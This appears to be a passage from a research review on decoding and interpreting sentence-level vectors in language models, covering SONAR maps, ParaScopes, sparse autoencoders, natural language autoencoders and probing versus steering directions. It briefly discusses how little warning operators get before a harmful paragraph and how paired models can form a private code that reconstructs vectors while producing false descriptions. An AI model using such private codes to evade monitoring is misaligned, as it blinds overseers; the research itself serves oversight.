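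Another experiment partly addresses the problem. The team prompted a different model, Gemma 2 9B, for two paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture, and applied the continuation method to states near the break. Across 20 pairs of topics, the similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Both topics were in the prompt from the start, so a general memory of the prompt would not explain the sudden rise.

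This timing gives little warning to an operator who wants to stop a harmful paragraph. The new topic becomes readable about when the model starts writing the paragraph, though still before the first harmful word.

The continuation method also provides evidence that the model uses the decoded information, which the SONAR map does not. In one experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues mixed the layers of two recorded states, one from before a paragraph on kidney disease and one from before a paragraph on monster trucks. For this pair of topics, and with the rest of the text removed, replacing roughly layers 25 to 35 of 42 had the largest effect on which topic the model wrote about. The researchers say more research is needed on how far the decoded signals cause the model's normal behaviour.

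### Vectors without a public decoder

SONAR suits both kinds of study because Duquenne and colleagues trained it to be decodable and published it. Its vector space is also fixed, so one sparse autoencoder works for every model that uses the same version of SONAR. Vectors that a language model learns for its own predictions may lack all of these advantages.

A sparse autoencoder could still work on sentence vectors, because it needs only a large number of vectors and the text that goes with each one. Researchers could produce both by running ordinary text through a model such as Thought Gestalt. But the feature labels would be reliable only if each vector mainly represented its own sentence. A Thought Gestalt vector can also contain information from earlier sentences, so the sentences that activate a feature might appear to have nothing in common unless the labeller also saw the preceding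 text.

Researchers could get text out of such vectors by fitting a linear map into SONAR's space, as in *ParaScopes*. They could fit a new map for each model, so differences in coordinates between training runs would matter little. It is harder to ensure that the vector contains the sentence's details in a form that a linear map can extract. *ParaScopes* provides some evidence on this, because Llama wasn't trained to make its states decodable by SONAR either. The map recovered the subject of most paragraphs Llama had yet to write, but very few facts. A sentence that the model has already processed should be easier to recover, but the result is still a reason to expect a map to recover topics more easily than details.

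Hwang and Jeon came closest to testing how readability and usefulness interact. They built two kinds of sentence vector from GPT-2, without SONAR. They trained one kind to reproduce its own sentence and the other to predict the next reasoning step from the question and earlier steps. Between 98.5% and 100% of sentences could be recovered exactly from the reproducing vectors. When the model reasoned only in vectors, its average score over the four sets of problems was 43.5% with the reproducing kind and 59.4% with the predictive kind.

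In this small model, the vectors that were easiest to read were worse for reasoning. But adding a penalty that pulled the predictive vectors towards the reproducing ones left the average score at 59.1%, although it lowered the score on logic problems and raised it on planning problems. Some pressure towards readable vectors may therefore do little harm to overall performance.

Hwang and Jeon's vectors are still not a full test of jointly trained vectors, because they were trained to suit a frozen decoder. Nobody seems to have applied a sparse autoencoder or a map into SONAR to the vectors of Thought Gestalt or Dynamic Large Concept Models.

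Another approach is to train one language model to describe an internal vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description, as in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). This method does not need a public sentence space, and in principle it should work on any vector that can be fed to a language model.

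A good reconstruction does not prove that the description is true, because the two models could develop a private code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that training begins with Claude's summaries of the preceding text, which gives the descriptions a sensible starting point. In a follow-up experiment in summer 2026, researchers started training from implausible statements instead. The models reconstructed the vectors almost as accurately as usual, but 99.3% of the statements they produced were implausible. SONAR has some protection against this because its decoder learned to reproduce and translate real sentences.

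### Features that a model uses

A classifier can detect a property that the model ignores. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues that addresses this. They used a linear probe to find the direction of a property, removed that direction from the model's vectors and measured how much the model's performance changed. For a direction w of length 1, the simplest form of the removal is

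x′ = x − (w · x) · w

If performance stays the same, the model probably did not need the information in that direction.

The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing it, even if the model uses that concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two in three token models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed directions with the same kind of formula as Anthropic's template lens and varied its constant λ. With a small λ, the formula gives less weight to directions in which the texts vary regardless of the concept, which helps detection. With a very large λ, it gives the difference between the average vectors of texts with and without the concept.

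To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each intervention so that all of them had the same side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detector was not the best steering direction in any of the three models. Steering worked best with directions closer to the plain difference.

They also used a linear map to transfer directions from one model to another. Transferred detectors kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while transferred steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. Most pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria, but the tendency matters for methods like *ParaScopes*, because a map into SONAR's space may work well enough for recognising a topic in a new model's vectors but poorly for changing what the model does.

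The decoder and the main network of a model such as the Large Concept Model might use different features of a SONAR vector. In the training-programme experiments, the vectors of Spanish sentences differed from those of their English translations by a small, nearly constant shift across about 300 sentence pairs. This direction could be labelled "source language" and would be a good detector of it, but adding the shift to an English vector did not change the decoded text, so the decoder apparently ignored it.

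A main network that continues from its own vectors could still respond to that shift. Researchers could check this with the downloadable model that Musacchio and colleagues trained, by removing the language direction from the context vectors and measuring how far the predicted next vector moves. As a control, they would compare this with the effect of removing a random direction of the same size. The same experiment with Pochinkov and Darmawan's 131,072 features would show which ones affect the main network's predictions.
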